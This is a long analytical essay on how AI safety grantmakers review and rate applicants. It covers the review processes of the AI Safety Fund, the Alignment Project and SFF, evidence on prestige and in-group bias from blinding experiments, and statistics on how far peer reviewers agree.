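Industry and government programmes have begun to bring outsiders into AI safety funding, though they differ in how much they disclose about their review process. The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and has more than $10 million from several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, and four members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024) describes plans for an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience.

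The AI Safety Fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It later issued open calls. Its *RFP* (2024) for cybersecurity projects lists eight criteria, including impact, feasibility, relevance, technical qualifications and a plan for getting feedback from the wider research community. In the same call, the fund promises that applicants can criticize its backers without losing their chance of a grant.

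In 2025 the fund chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or say who made the final choice. The winners included established safety groups, such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, and universities, such as Caltech and Morgan State. The Forum has managed the fund directly since the Meridian Institute began to close, so a body founded by the four companies now runs a fund meant to be independent of them. Some AI companies review proposals themselves. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* promises that the company will finish its reviews within a week of the deadline, and puts relevance first among its criteria.

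The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which has much clearer rules. Its money comes from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria:

- Relevance to the project's research priorities.
- Feasibility within the time and budget.
- Innovation beyond small improvements to existing work.
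- Actionability, meaning clear outputs and a way for others to use them.
- Capacity of the team and its resources to deliver.

An application has to pass all five criteria, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains who applies them. Research sponsors from the institute review short expressions of interest, then help the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel assesses the full applications and makes recommendations, and a selection board decides. The sponsors can't sit on the panel because they might become advocates for applicants they have spent weeks helping. Each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria.

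The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The institute's own staff therefore rejected nearly nine in ten applications before the independent panel saw any, and the panel and board rejected about four in ten of the rest. Insiders thus did most of the selection. The panel was independent of the sponsors, but its members may still have come from the safety community.

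Outsiders do influence the project's direction, though. The advisers listed by the UK AI Security Institute include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar, as well as Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research. Advisers with university posts can still have ties to applicants. The Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio, also an adviser, founded LawZero, which received one of the first grants. Under its rules, the institute considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

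ARIA, a UK government research agency that also supports the Alignment Project, scores proposals differently in its Safeguarded AI programme. Reviewers score each criterion, then give an overall score based on their judgement rather than a sum or average. ARIA expects good proposals to be very strong on some criteria and weaker on others. It might therefore still consider a brilliant proof of doubtful relevance, whereas the Alignment Project's rules would exclude it if it failed the relevance test.

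## The case that ratings mostly record reputation

AI safety is a small field. By rough estimates that circulate among grantmakers, 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants and perhaps 1,400 work in the field full-time. Raters have usually heard something about the groups they rate, and they seldom have time to check it. A high score may then show only that a group is well known and well liked, in which case a donor could learn about as much by asking raters which names they recognize. Sceptics doubt that bringing in outside reviewers would help much, because even reviewers with no friends in the field recognize its famous names.

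### How a reputation gets into a score

Prestige affects a rating when the organization's name itself raises the score. Suppose Kestrel Lab and a more famous group send a funder the same plan for testing whether models hide their abilities. If prestige matters, the famous group will get a higher score, and the difference will disappear when the funder scores the plans without seeing the names.

The halo effect occurs when one good impression raises a rater's opinion of unrelated qualities. A rater who admires Kestrel's proofs may also give the lab high marks for management and budgeting without having looked at either. Hiding the lab's name wouldn't prevent this, because the proofs are in the application. A funder could detect it by asking for a separate score for each quality and checking whether the scores correlate more than the facts justify.

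Raters with in-group bias favour people who resemble them. A recommender who entered the field through MATS might trust a team of MATS graduates who share the recommender's vocabulary, while someone who had spent a career in Congress would see nothing special in them. The bias shows when raters who share the applicants' background score an application higher than other raters do.

### What participants in AI safety funding have noticed

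Mowshowitz's account of his 2021 round as an SFF recommender describes something like all three. SFF has no formal tie to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Yet Mowshowitz wrote that EA reputations and relationships strongly influenced the panel, and that most of the $9.6 million went to organizations with explicit EA branding. He advised applicants who wanted more money to associate with insiders, but not so closely that a recommender would have to withdraw.

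He gave several reasons why this works. Insiders hear about the round and know what persuades recommenders. A recommender who knows an applicant, or trusts someone who does, can skip hours of checking. Applicants with credible EA labels got the benefit of the doubt. Only the last is clearly a bias, since personal knowledge of an applicant can be good evidence.

Two cases show how hard it is to tell whether recommenders are judging an organization's work or its reputation. Some recommenders liked Ought, a nonprofit that was building research tools on a language model, and Mowshowitz thought much of their enthusiasm came from knowing its staff, whom he didn't know. Recommenders objected that ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a nuclear war, had miscalculated the yearly chance of such a war and had not corrected the figure. Mowshowitz agreed about the error but suspected that they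 were holding an outsider to a stricter standard, and he expected to find similar errors in analyses by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. ALLFED denied the mistake, then revised its estimate after talking with him. The panel had broadly agreed to fund ALLFED despite the objection.

Mowshowitz was a participant with strong opinions. He had said he was not an effective altruist, and he was frustrated that he couldn't persuade the other participants of his worries about the movement. He also didn't report what share of the applicants had EA branding. If EA-branded applicants made up most of the good ones, they might have received most of the money even with the names hidden.

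His own later ratings raise the same question. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, written after his third round, he admits that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable." He sorts organizations by his confidence that they are good choices, but warns that low confidence often means only that he lacked the time to investigate. He also tells readers to assume that groups he didn't already know got less attention than they deserved. His confidence levels therefore partly reflect which groups he knew. His top pick was Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organization, and he disclosed long relationships with everyone involved and a seat on the board of its former parent. Those relationships may have biased him, or he may have learned through them that the work was good.

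In a census posted on the EA Forum in 2025, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, looked for professional in-group bias among people who make grants for Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, SFF and a smaller funder, Macroscopic Ventures. From their public biographies, the director counted one definite expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with slight political experience. Counting a borderline case as half an expert and slight experience as 15% of one gave the equivalent of 5 advocates, compared with 19 researchers. The director thinks this imbalance explains why the funders make about three research grants in AI governance for every advocacy grant.

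The ratio of researchers to advocates is about two to one if the five borderline people all count as advocates, and almost nine to one if they all count as researchers. The census can't show that researchers favour other researchers, though, because nobody compared how the two groups score the same proposal. Researchers might also fund research for good reasons. The director also had a stake in the answer, because Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund the Center for AI Policy.

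### Experiments that hide or change the name

Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on ratings of AI safety organizations. The closest evidence comes from science, where researchers have varied what reviewers know about the author.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. Among papers that the blind reviewers rated alike, the odds of a favourable score from the other group were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those with an author at a top university, and 2.10 times as high for those with an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. These differences would raise a 30% chance of a favourable score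 to about 41%, 40% and 47% respectively.

These figures may overstate the effect of the name. Reviewers could bid for the papers they wanted, and sighted reviewers favoured papers from top institutions, so they may have received papers they already expected to like. The blind scores were also only a rough guide to quality, since the correlation between two blind reviewers of the same paper was just 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, sighted reviewers will rate those papers higher than the blind scores predict, even if they ignore the names.

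An experiment with a single paper avoids the second problem, because the paper's quality can't vary. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, two members of the research team. Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42, and both worked at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The comparison below covers the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not have influenced their decision to take part.

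| Author shown on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Nobody | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The reviewers also answered six narrower questions, such as whether the information was new, whether the data supported the conclusions, and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Smith's name raised the scores on all six. A laureate's name might be some evidence that calculations a reviewer can't check are correct, but it can't improve a table the reviewer can see, so prestige had created a halo effect.

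This evidence counts against a popular remedy, which is to score applications on a written rubric with a fixed number of points for each criterion. The director who compiled the grantmaker census wants funders to do this. A rubric makes raters state what they value, and a rater who wanted to help a friend would have to lie about specific facts. But the reviewers of Smith's paper were presumably honest, and his name still influenced their answers to specific questions.

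The gap in prestige between a Nobel laureate and a beginner is wider than most gaps in AI safety, and the experiment used only one paper in one field. Huber and colleagues doubt that friendship explains the result, since few of the reviewers could have known Smith personally and he would never learn who they were. AI safety raters often know the people they rate, so friendship could add to the effect of prestige.

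Letting reviewers choose what they read partly protected Inoua, the unknown author. When the invitation itself named him, the people who agreed to review the paper were more lenient, and his disadvantage compared with the anonymous version was no longer statistically clear. Recommenders who choose which applications to study closely may select themselves in the same way, which would help an obscure group if anyone chose to study its application.

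A famous institution seems to influence ratings less than a famous author does, at least when little is at stake. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract, and varied the prestige of the author's university and country. The ratings hardly changed, and any average effect was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. But the scientists knew that their ratings would not affect any decision, and they had been told to read the abstract carefully, whereas a busy recommender might not read an application from an obscure university at all.

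### Hiding names on grant applications

Grant proposals resemble AI safety applications more than finished papers do. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, had scientists review 1,200 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health, both as written and with the applicants' identities removed. They wanted to learn why Black scientists' applications scored worse than white scientists'.

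Removing applicants' identities left Black scientists' scores almost unchanged but made white scientists' scores worse, by 0.16 points on a nine-point scale in a sample matched to the Black applicants and by 0.25 in a random sample. This roughly halved the gap between the groups, although the result of the main planned test, which used the matched sample, was not statistically significant.

The white applicants may have benefited from their reputations and institutions. But they had also written their applications expecting reviewers to know who they were. A leader in some technique might leave out details of the method, trusting the name to reassure reviewers, and without the name the application looks incomplete. Nakamura and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. If the missing details caused the effect, it would fade once applicants learned to write for blind reviewers.

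Staff also spent two to eight hours blinding each application, plus time checking it, and reviewers could still name the applicant or research group about 22% of the time. Reviewers would probably do so more often in AI safety. For example, anyone who had followed the field in 2016 would have recognized MIRI from a page about logical uncertainty.

### Do raters favour their own kind?

The best evidence on in-group bias comes from *Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026), which analysed 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, a funder of basic research. Several reviewers scored each application and each reviewer scored many, so the researchers could compare scores for the same proposal while allowing for how harshly each reviewer scored in general.

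In the first round, reviewers who shared both citizenship and country of work with an applicant scored the project 0.164 points higher on a five-point scale. Sharing a gender added only 0.024 points. Reviewers at elite institutions showed no sign of favouring applicants from other elite institutions.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub found that reviewers from the applicant's own country gave more top scores than other reviewers but no more bottom ones, which looks like favouritism. If these reviewers were scoring differently because they knew more about the applicant, they should have been more confident in both directions and given more very low scores too. The result held after the researchers allowed for shared research topics and co-authors.

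The effect was modest, about a sixth of the typical spread in scores. One extra panel member with the same citizenship and country was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of funding, from an average of 14.2%. That figure is only a correlation, because each proposal had a single panel.

People who have worked or lived together usually have a stronger bond than people who share a nationality, so the bias could be larger in AI safety. It would also be harder to identify, because members of the same AI safety circle often agree about which dangers are real, while physicists from the same country needn't agree about physics. A high score may therefore reflect shared beliefs rather than loyalty. SFF could still try the same analysis, since its software records several recommenders' valuations of each application. With about a dozen recommenders a year, it would need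 to combine many rounds.

### Rankings built on reputation

Some rankings measure reputation on purpose. The company QS bases 30% of a university's score in its world ranking on a survey of academics and 15% on a survey of employers. Such surveys can be badly wrong when people rate what they don't know. Malcolm Gladwell recounts in *The Order of Things* (2011) that Thomas Brennan, a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, asked about a hundred lawyers to rank ten law schools. As Brennan remembered it, they put Penn State near the middle, though it had no law school at the time.

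The closest parallel to a ranking of AI safety organizations was the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann's programme at the University of Pennsylvania published for more than a decade. The programme invited academics, journalists, donors and think tank staff to nominate and rank think tanks around the world. Critics, including Enrique Mendizabal of the network On Think Tanks, objected that the index compared groups with very different aims, and that nobody could know the work of thousands of think tanks. Without that knowledge, voters had little choice but to reward familiar names.

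AI safety is a small enough field that raters can know many of the organizations firsthand, so their ratings should reflect more than reputation. But raters in a small field are also more likely to have friends and rivals among the organizations they rate, which could bias their ratings.

### The reply: reputations are often earned

Defenders of peer ratings can accept most of these findings and still want raters to see the applicant's name. A proposal's success depends a lot on who carries it out. A group that has delivered three useful tools is more likely to deliver a new one than a group that has delivered none, and a rater who doesn't consider this record ignores some of the best evidence available. The National Institutes of Health asks reviewers to judge the investigators.

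Knowing a group's track record can help a rater a great deal. Suppose that 40% of projects by groups with a good record turn out useful, compared with 10% of projects by newcomers, and that a useful project is three times as likely as a useless one to have an impressive proposal. A project with an impressive proposal then has a 25% chance of being useful if it comes from a newcomer and a 67% chance if it comes from a group with a good record, but a rater who didn't know who wrote the proposals would have to score them the same.

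Support based on reputation also rewards past work. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz urges donors not to make groups prove their worth again every year, and to give people who have done exceptional work more support than their next project seems to merit. If donors never did this, people would have less reason to do excellent work that is hard to describe in an application.

Reviewers of science grants tend to agree more about investigators than about projects. A defender of ratings would say this is because ability is easier to judge than whether an idea will succeed. A sceptic would answer that the reviewers have all heard of the same investigators, and that some reviewers are only repeating what others have said about them.

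The reply justifies counting the track record once. A funder counts it twice if the group's name has already improved a rater's opinion of the proposal, as the name did with Smith's paper, and the funder then adds credit for the record. In the example above, this would raise the established group's apparent chance of success from 67% to 92%. Double counting puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found newcomers underrepresented at those where reviewers saw authors' names, though the conferences may have differed in other ways.

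Judging the person can also introduce other biases. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a Canadian funder that ran two kinds of review. When reviewers focused on the scientist, 13.9% of men's applications succeeded, compared with 9.2% of women's. When they focused on the proposed science, men's and women's success rates did not differ significantly.

### Telling earned reputation from fame

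An earned reputation should predict something the proposal alone does not. A funder could test this by having some raters score proposals with names and others without, then checking years later which scores better matched the results, such as whether engineers adopted a proposed tool. The names added real information, rather than just fame, only if the scores given with names matched better.

The funder would have to account for differences in funding. Famous groups get larger grants, which let them hire more staff and produce more results, so reputation can appear to predict success because it attracts money. Comparing projects with similar budgets would help, as would tracking good proposals that missed out on a grant but found money elsewhere.

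A quicker test is whether a group's ratings fall after its main result turns out to be wrong. If they barely move, raters were probably not relying on its results. Raters should also be able to name the work that earned their trust. Someone who gives Kestrel Lab a 9 and can describe two of its proofs has offered a reason that others can check, whereas someone who says "everyone says they're excellent" is repeating other people's opinions.

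Nakamura and colleagues point to two-stage review, in which raters judge the science before they learn who wrote the application. An AI safety funder could ask raters to submit a final score for the plan, then tell them who the team is and ask them to explain any change they would make. A rater could easily defend going from 5 to 8 because the team has already built similar software. This wouldn't work for MIRI or any other group whose style raters would recognize, but it could work well for newcomers, who are unknown to raters and lose the most when famous groups get the benefit of the doubt.

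## How far expert reviewers of science grants agree

A famous name pushes ratings in one direction, so a funder can look for the bias and try to correct it. Ratings also vary by chance. If two experts would score the same application very differently, the outcome depends on which of them reads it. Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens in AI safety. Researchers have studied it in science funding for more than forty years, because agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have several scientists score each proposal and keep the scores.

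### Measuring agreement

Suppose every qualified reviewer scored every proposal. Each proposal's average would be its consensus score, and individual reviewers would scatter around it. Single-rater reliability, $r$, is the variance between proposals divided by the total variance:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the consensus scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of individual scores around them. The expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals is also $r$. If $r$ is 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers who compare the same pair of proposals will prefer the same one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If $r$ is 0.5, they will agree about 67% of the time.

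Funders usually average several scores, which cancels some of the scatter. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ reviewers:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.2, then the reliability of one reviewer's rating, $r$, is 0.2 / (3 − 2 × 0.2), or about 0.08. With twelve reviewers, the formula gives the average a reliability of 0.5. The table shows how the average's reliability improves from three starting points, all of which come up in the studies below.

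| Reviewers | One reviewer at 0.08 | One reviewer at 0.2 | One reviewer at 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The formula assumes that reviewers err independently. The NeurIPS reviewers of 2014 apparently didn't, since their committees agreed less than it predicts.

### The main studies

For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers score 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Half had been funded and half rejected. The new scores would have reversed the funding decision for a quarter of the proposals, compared with half if scores were random. The researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended roughly half on luck.

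Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected to the word "reversal" because the new reviewers had not decided anything. Cole and colleagues had ranked the 50 proposals in each field by average score, once for each set of reviewers, and counted those that moved from one half of the ranking to the other. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.60 to 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve, such correlations imply that 27% to 30% of proposals will switch halves, so the count made the disagreement sound more dramatic without adding information. Harnad also pointed out that more reviewers would have raised the correlations. With just under four reviewers per proposal, the correlations imply a reliability of roughly 0.3 for one reviewer, which is fairly high for this literature.

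The Australian Research Council's reviewers agreed less. *A Multilevel Cross-Classified Modelling Approach to Peer Review of Grant Proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2003) analysed 10,023 ratings of 2,331 proposals. Single-rater reliability was about as low in science (0.19) as in the social sciences and humanities (0.21).

In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier, Molly Carnes and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin had 43 scientists review 25 NIH applications under NIH's own instructions. The team found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. One reason, they told Hamilton (2018) in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, was that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses, although each reviewer was internally consistent.

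Those 25 applications had about three ratings each, too few for a precise estimate. For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues paid 412 scientists $300 each to review three proposals from a pool of 48, so each proposal received about 26 reviews. For overall impact, the score that counts most at NIH, three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, and twelve would have been needed to reach 0.5.

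Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.3. They agreed least about significance and innovation. Ranking proposals on significance with a reliability of 0.5 would have required averaging scores from 17 reviewers, which means a single reviewer's score had a reliability of only about 0.06.

Forscher and colleagues replaced every name with an invented one and dropped reviewers who noticed, so the reviewers' agreement about investigators can't come from shared gossip, the source sceptics suspect. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers counted past grants and publications. Almost anyone who did that would give similar scores, whether or not scientists with long publication lists do better science.

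### How comparing only good proposals hides agreement

All 25 applications in Pier's study had won funding, some after revision. Reviewers might easily tell an excellent proposal from a poor one and still disagree about which of two excellent proposals is better. Including only proposals of similar quality, a problem called range restriction, can therefore sharply lower measured reliability even if the reviewers stay the same.

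If nine organizations have consensus scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, those scores have a variance of 6.67. If reviewers' scores scatter around them with a variance of 4, single-rater reliability is 6.67 / 10.67, or 0.63. Among only the organizations at 7, 8 and 9, the consensus scores have a variance of 0.67, so reliability falls to 0.67 / 4.67, or 0.14, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

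Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, used real scores to show how much the range of quality among applications affects estimates of reliability. Their 2,076 NIH applications covered the full range, including those NIH had turned down. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. A much smaller set of 72 biomedical proposals, reviewed for another programme, gave nearly the same figures (0.37 and 0.64). But when the researchers kept only about the best two-thirds of either set, the usual statistical method gave an estimate of exactly zero.

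They had picked the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they were testing, which lowers the estimate further. A proposal that reached the top group because of one generous score will usually have lower scores from its other reviewers, and this looks like disagreement. Under a bell-curve model with NIH's figure of 0.61, the estimate for the top half would be zero even though those proposals still had about 60% of the full pool's variance in consensus scores. The method can also easily return zero by chance when each proposal has only two or three reviewers.

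The reply clearly refutes the claim that NIH review is arbitrary, but it explains Pier's result less fully, because the applications had been chosen by earlier reviewers, not by the 43 reviewers in the study. If NIH's earlier choice of about the top 18% was as reliable as an average of three scores, a rough calculation puts the expected single-rater reliability among the winners at about 0.2. Pier's estimate was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only 0.14. If NIH had picked the best 18% perfectly, the expected figure would drop to about 0.1, which is within that interval. So range restriction explains the whole result only if the earlier reviewers chose very well. Otherwise, some of the shortfall must come from chance in a small sample or from reviewers taking a mock exercise less seriously.

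Forscher and colleagues' study has the same problem to a lesser degree. NIH eventually funded all 48 projects, but the study used an earlier, rejected version of half of them. Even the Australian figures leave out roughly the weakest fifth of applications.

This reply may only partly reassure a funder, because NIH funds fewer than one application in five, so its hardest choices are among good proposals, where agreement is weakest. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether a proposal was fundable in 81% to 82% of the poorer cases but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. The cut-off exaggerates the contrast, because if one reviewer rates a proposal "fair" and another rates it "deficient", they count as agreeing to reject it. Erosheva and colleagues argue that reviewers might distinguish better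 among the best proposals if that were their only task. NIH asks them to rate each proposal on a scale meant for all applications, which encourages them to focus on weeding out the worst.

### Two large studies from 2026

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer's rating ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the reliability of the average ratings the funders used ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. Erosheva and colleagues used a more lenient convention, in which "good" starts at 0.6, so the two teams describe similar numbers quite differently.

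Reviewers' scores can be close together without being reliable, as happened at one of the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam. A reviewer's score there typically differed from the application's average by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust, another of the funders. Yet Dam had the lower single-rater reliability, 0.18 compared with 0.26, because its reviewers gave nearly everything a similar score and so hardly distinguished between applications. The Kavli figures come from only twelve reviewers and may reflect their habits.

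The same distinction may explain an apparent exception. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among European reviewers. They attributed it partly to the high quality of the proposals. If nearly every proposal is good, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell which is best.

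Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, though the team had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice problems that others miss, or funders may send them the hardest cases. Correcting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer generally was would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application, which reviewer training can't easily fix.

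In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) studied more than 160,000 reviews of proposals to use ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Since 2021, most applicants have had to have one of their team rank ten rival proposals. Two reviewers comparing the same two proposals preferred the same one 56% to 57% of the time, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.2 for a single reviewer. The senior astronomers on ALMA's earlier panels agreed no more often before they discussed the proposals. About 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank. Some of that spread is unavoidable because each reviewer ranks a different set of ten. But each proposal gets ten reviews, so their average should have a reliability of about 0.7.

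The next table brings the estimates together. Where the researchers gave only one of the two figures, the Spearman–Brown formula supplies the other.

| Study | Proposals compared | One reviewer | Average (reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | Half funded, half rejected | about 0.3 | 0.60–0.66 (almost 4) |
| Jayasinghe and colleagues | Weakest fifth removed | 0.19–0.21 | about 0.5 (4) |
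| Pier and colleagues | Funded only | 0 | 0 (3) |
| Forscher and colleagues | Eventually funded, half in a rejected version | about 0.08 | 0.2 (3) |
| Erosheva and colleagues, NIH | Full range | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Full range | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3 to 5) |
| Carpenter and Corvillón | Full range | about 0.2 | about 0.7 (10) |

The two lowest estimates come from the two studies limited to projects that NIH eventually funded. Across a full range of applications, one expert's score has a reliability of about 0.2 to 0.35.

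### How many of the wrong proposals win

In *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, Bartoš and Martinková (2022) used the reliability of reviewers' ratings to estimate how often the wrong proposals are chosen. At NIH, where about three reviewers score each application and 18% are funded, they estimate that 40% of the funded applications are not in the true top 18%. A lottery would get 82% wrong, so review cuts the errors by about half. Most of the mistakes involve proposals close to the funding cutoff, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. But the estimate assumes that reviewers are measuring the right thing, and there will be more errors if they aren't.

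Simulations give similar results. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, summarizes an Australian analysis that repeatedly redrew the reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% lost in at least some of the redraws, though this includes applications that lost only occasionally. Only 9% of all the applications won every time. In another competition, where two reviewers read each proposal, even the top-ranked one would have lost its grant to an unlucky pairing 9% to 35% of the time.

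### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety organizations may well differ more in quality than NIH applications do. Most NIH applicants are trained scientists with a laboratory, whereas an AI safety funder may compare a group of forty researchers with a new team of two. If the variance in quality were twice NIH's, and raters' scores for the same organization varied no more than NIH reviewers' scores for the same application, single-rater reliability would rise from 0.34 to about 0.51.

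Raters in AI safety also share fewer standards. NIH gives all its reviewers the same criteria and a nine-point scale with descriptions of the scores. SFF's recommenders draw their own curves, and two of them may disagree about whether the danger a project addresses is real. If this doubled the scatter as well, reliability would fall back to 0.34. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Part of the extra scatter might also reflect differences in worldview, which a funder would not want to average away.

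Better review forms may not raise agreement much. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, a comment on this literature, Stephen Cole argued that reliability is low because scientists in every discipline agree little about work at the research frontier, not because the review system is at fault. Reviewers in established fields can at least check a proposal against a core of settled knowledge, which AI safety, as a young field, mostly lacks.

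NIH reviewers agreed least about a project's significance and most about applicants' track records. Whether a project would reduce the risk from AI is much like the question of significance. If AI safety experts behave similarly, a donor who sees them agree about an organization may be seeing agreement about its staff's track record, while the experts disagree about whether the work matters. They could also agree more than the NIH reviewers did for a bad reason, because they see the names and have often heard each other's opinions.

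The benefit of a wide range disappears once somebody has filtered the applicants. Almost every application that SFF's panels evaluate has already won a Speculation Grant, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute rejected nearly nine in ten applications to the Alignment Project before the panel saw any. A donor choosing among the groups that SFF has recommended is in a similar position to Pier's 43 reviewers, who looked at 25 applications that had all won funding before. As at NeurIPS, experts' scores should help more with ruling out weak groups than with ranking the rest.

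Panels in AI safety are also small. If one rater's reliability is 0.2 to 0.3, the average rating from two advisers who read the same paper, as in the 2016 review of MIRI, has a reliability of 0.33 to 0.46. The average from the six recommenders on SFF's main track in 2025 would reach 0.60 to 0.72 if all of them studied every application. They don't have time to, and when only one of them has looked into an applicant, the other five add little beyond first impressions.

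*APRES* (2026) reports that many pairs of language models gave conflicting verdicts on papers less often than the human committees at NeurIPS did, although some pairs from different model families agreed less than a random baseline. Adding models as reviewers might be cheap, but models with similar training probably share blind spots, so ten of them could agree closely and still count as far fewer than ten independent reviewers in the Spearman–Brown formula.

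SFF could measure the reliability of its own panels from the curves that recommenders draw before they meet, since discussion tends to bring a panel's members closer to agreement. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, found that discussion had this effect within panels but did not bring separate panels closer to each other. But a recommender who enters zero after skimming an application draws the same curve as one who enters zero after a day's reading, so SFF would first have to find out which applications each person had studied.

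## Whether raters of AI safety work differ in worldview or in noise

Low reliability shows that raters differ but not why. If two experts rate an organization 3 and 9 out of 10, they may have different beliefs about AI, or their ratings may be so noisy that each could have given the other's score on another day. The usual reliability figures can't distinguish these cases, and a funder should respond to them differently.

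Suppose one adviser tells a funder that AI will match people at most tasks in 3 years, and another says 25. If both are guesses that change from week to week, the average, 14 years, is probably a better estimate than either. If each adviser has a settled view, a plan based on the average may suit neither forecast. The funder might pay for five-year doctorates, which would end too late if AI reaches that level in 3 years. If it takes 25, the money might do more good founding a university department that trains people for decades.

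Averaging scores can have the same effect. Suppose half of a panel fears AI systems that deceive their developers, and the other half fears a government using AI to seize total power. Each half gives 10 to groups working on its own danger and 0 to groups working on the other, and everyone gives 6 to a general training programme. The programme averages 6 and the other groups average 5, so a funder who ranked by average would choose the programme, even though no rater ranked it first.

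That could still be right for a funder who can't tell which half is correct. If a score of 6 stands for 60% as much good as a 10, the training programme does the most good in expectation. But if a 10 stands for 100 units of good and a 6 for six units, a specialist group with an even chance of being relevant would do 50 units of good in expectation, and the programme would do six. When raters' worldviews differ, a funder should therefore average estimates of how much good each grant would do, because averaging scores or arrival dates can give a very different answer.

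### The parts of a disagreement

Cortes and Lawrence's model of NeurIPS scores needs only one more term to cover raters who score the same organization more than once:

$$y_{ijt} = q_i + h_j + w_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives organization $i$ on occasion $t$, and $q_i$ is the part that all raters share. Disagreement comes from the other terms:

- **General harshness ($h_j$).** A funder can correct for this by subtracting each rater's own average, provided the raters saw similar organizations.
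- **Stable opinions about particular organizations ($w_{ij}$).** A rater who expects danger only from far larger models will mark Kestrel Lab down every time.
- **Changes within one person ($e_{ijt}$).** A rater reads the same file on Kestrel in March and in September and gives it 5, then 7, perhaps because of a recent conversation or a different reading of the question.

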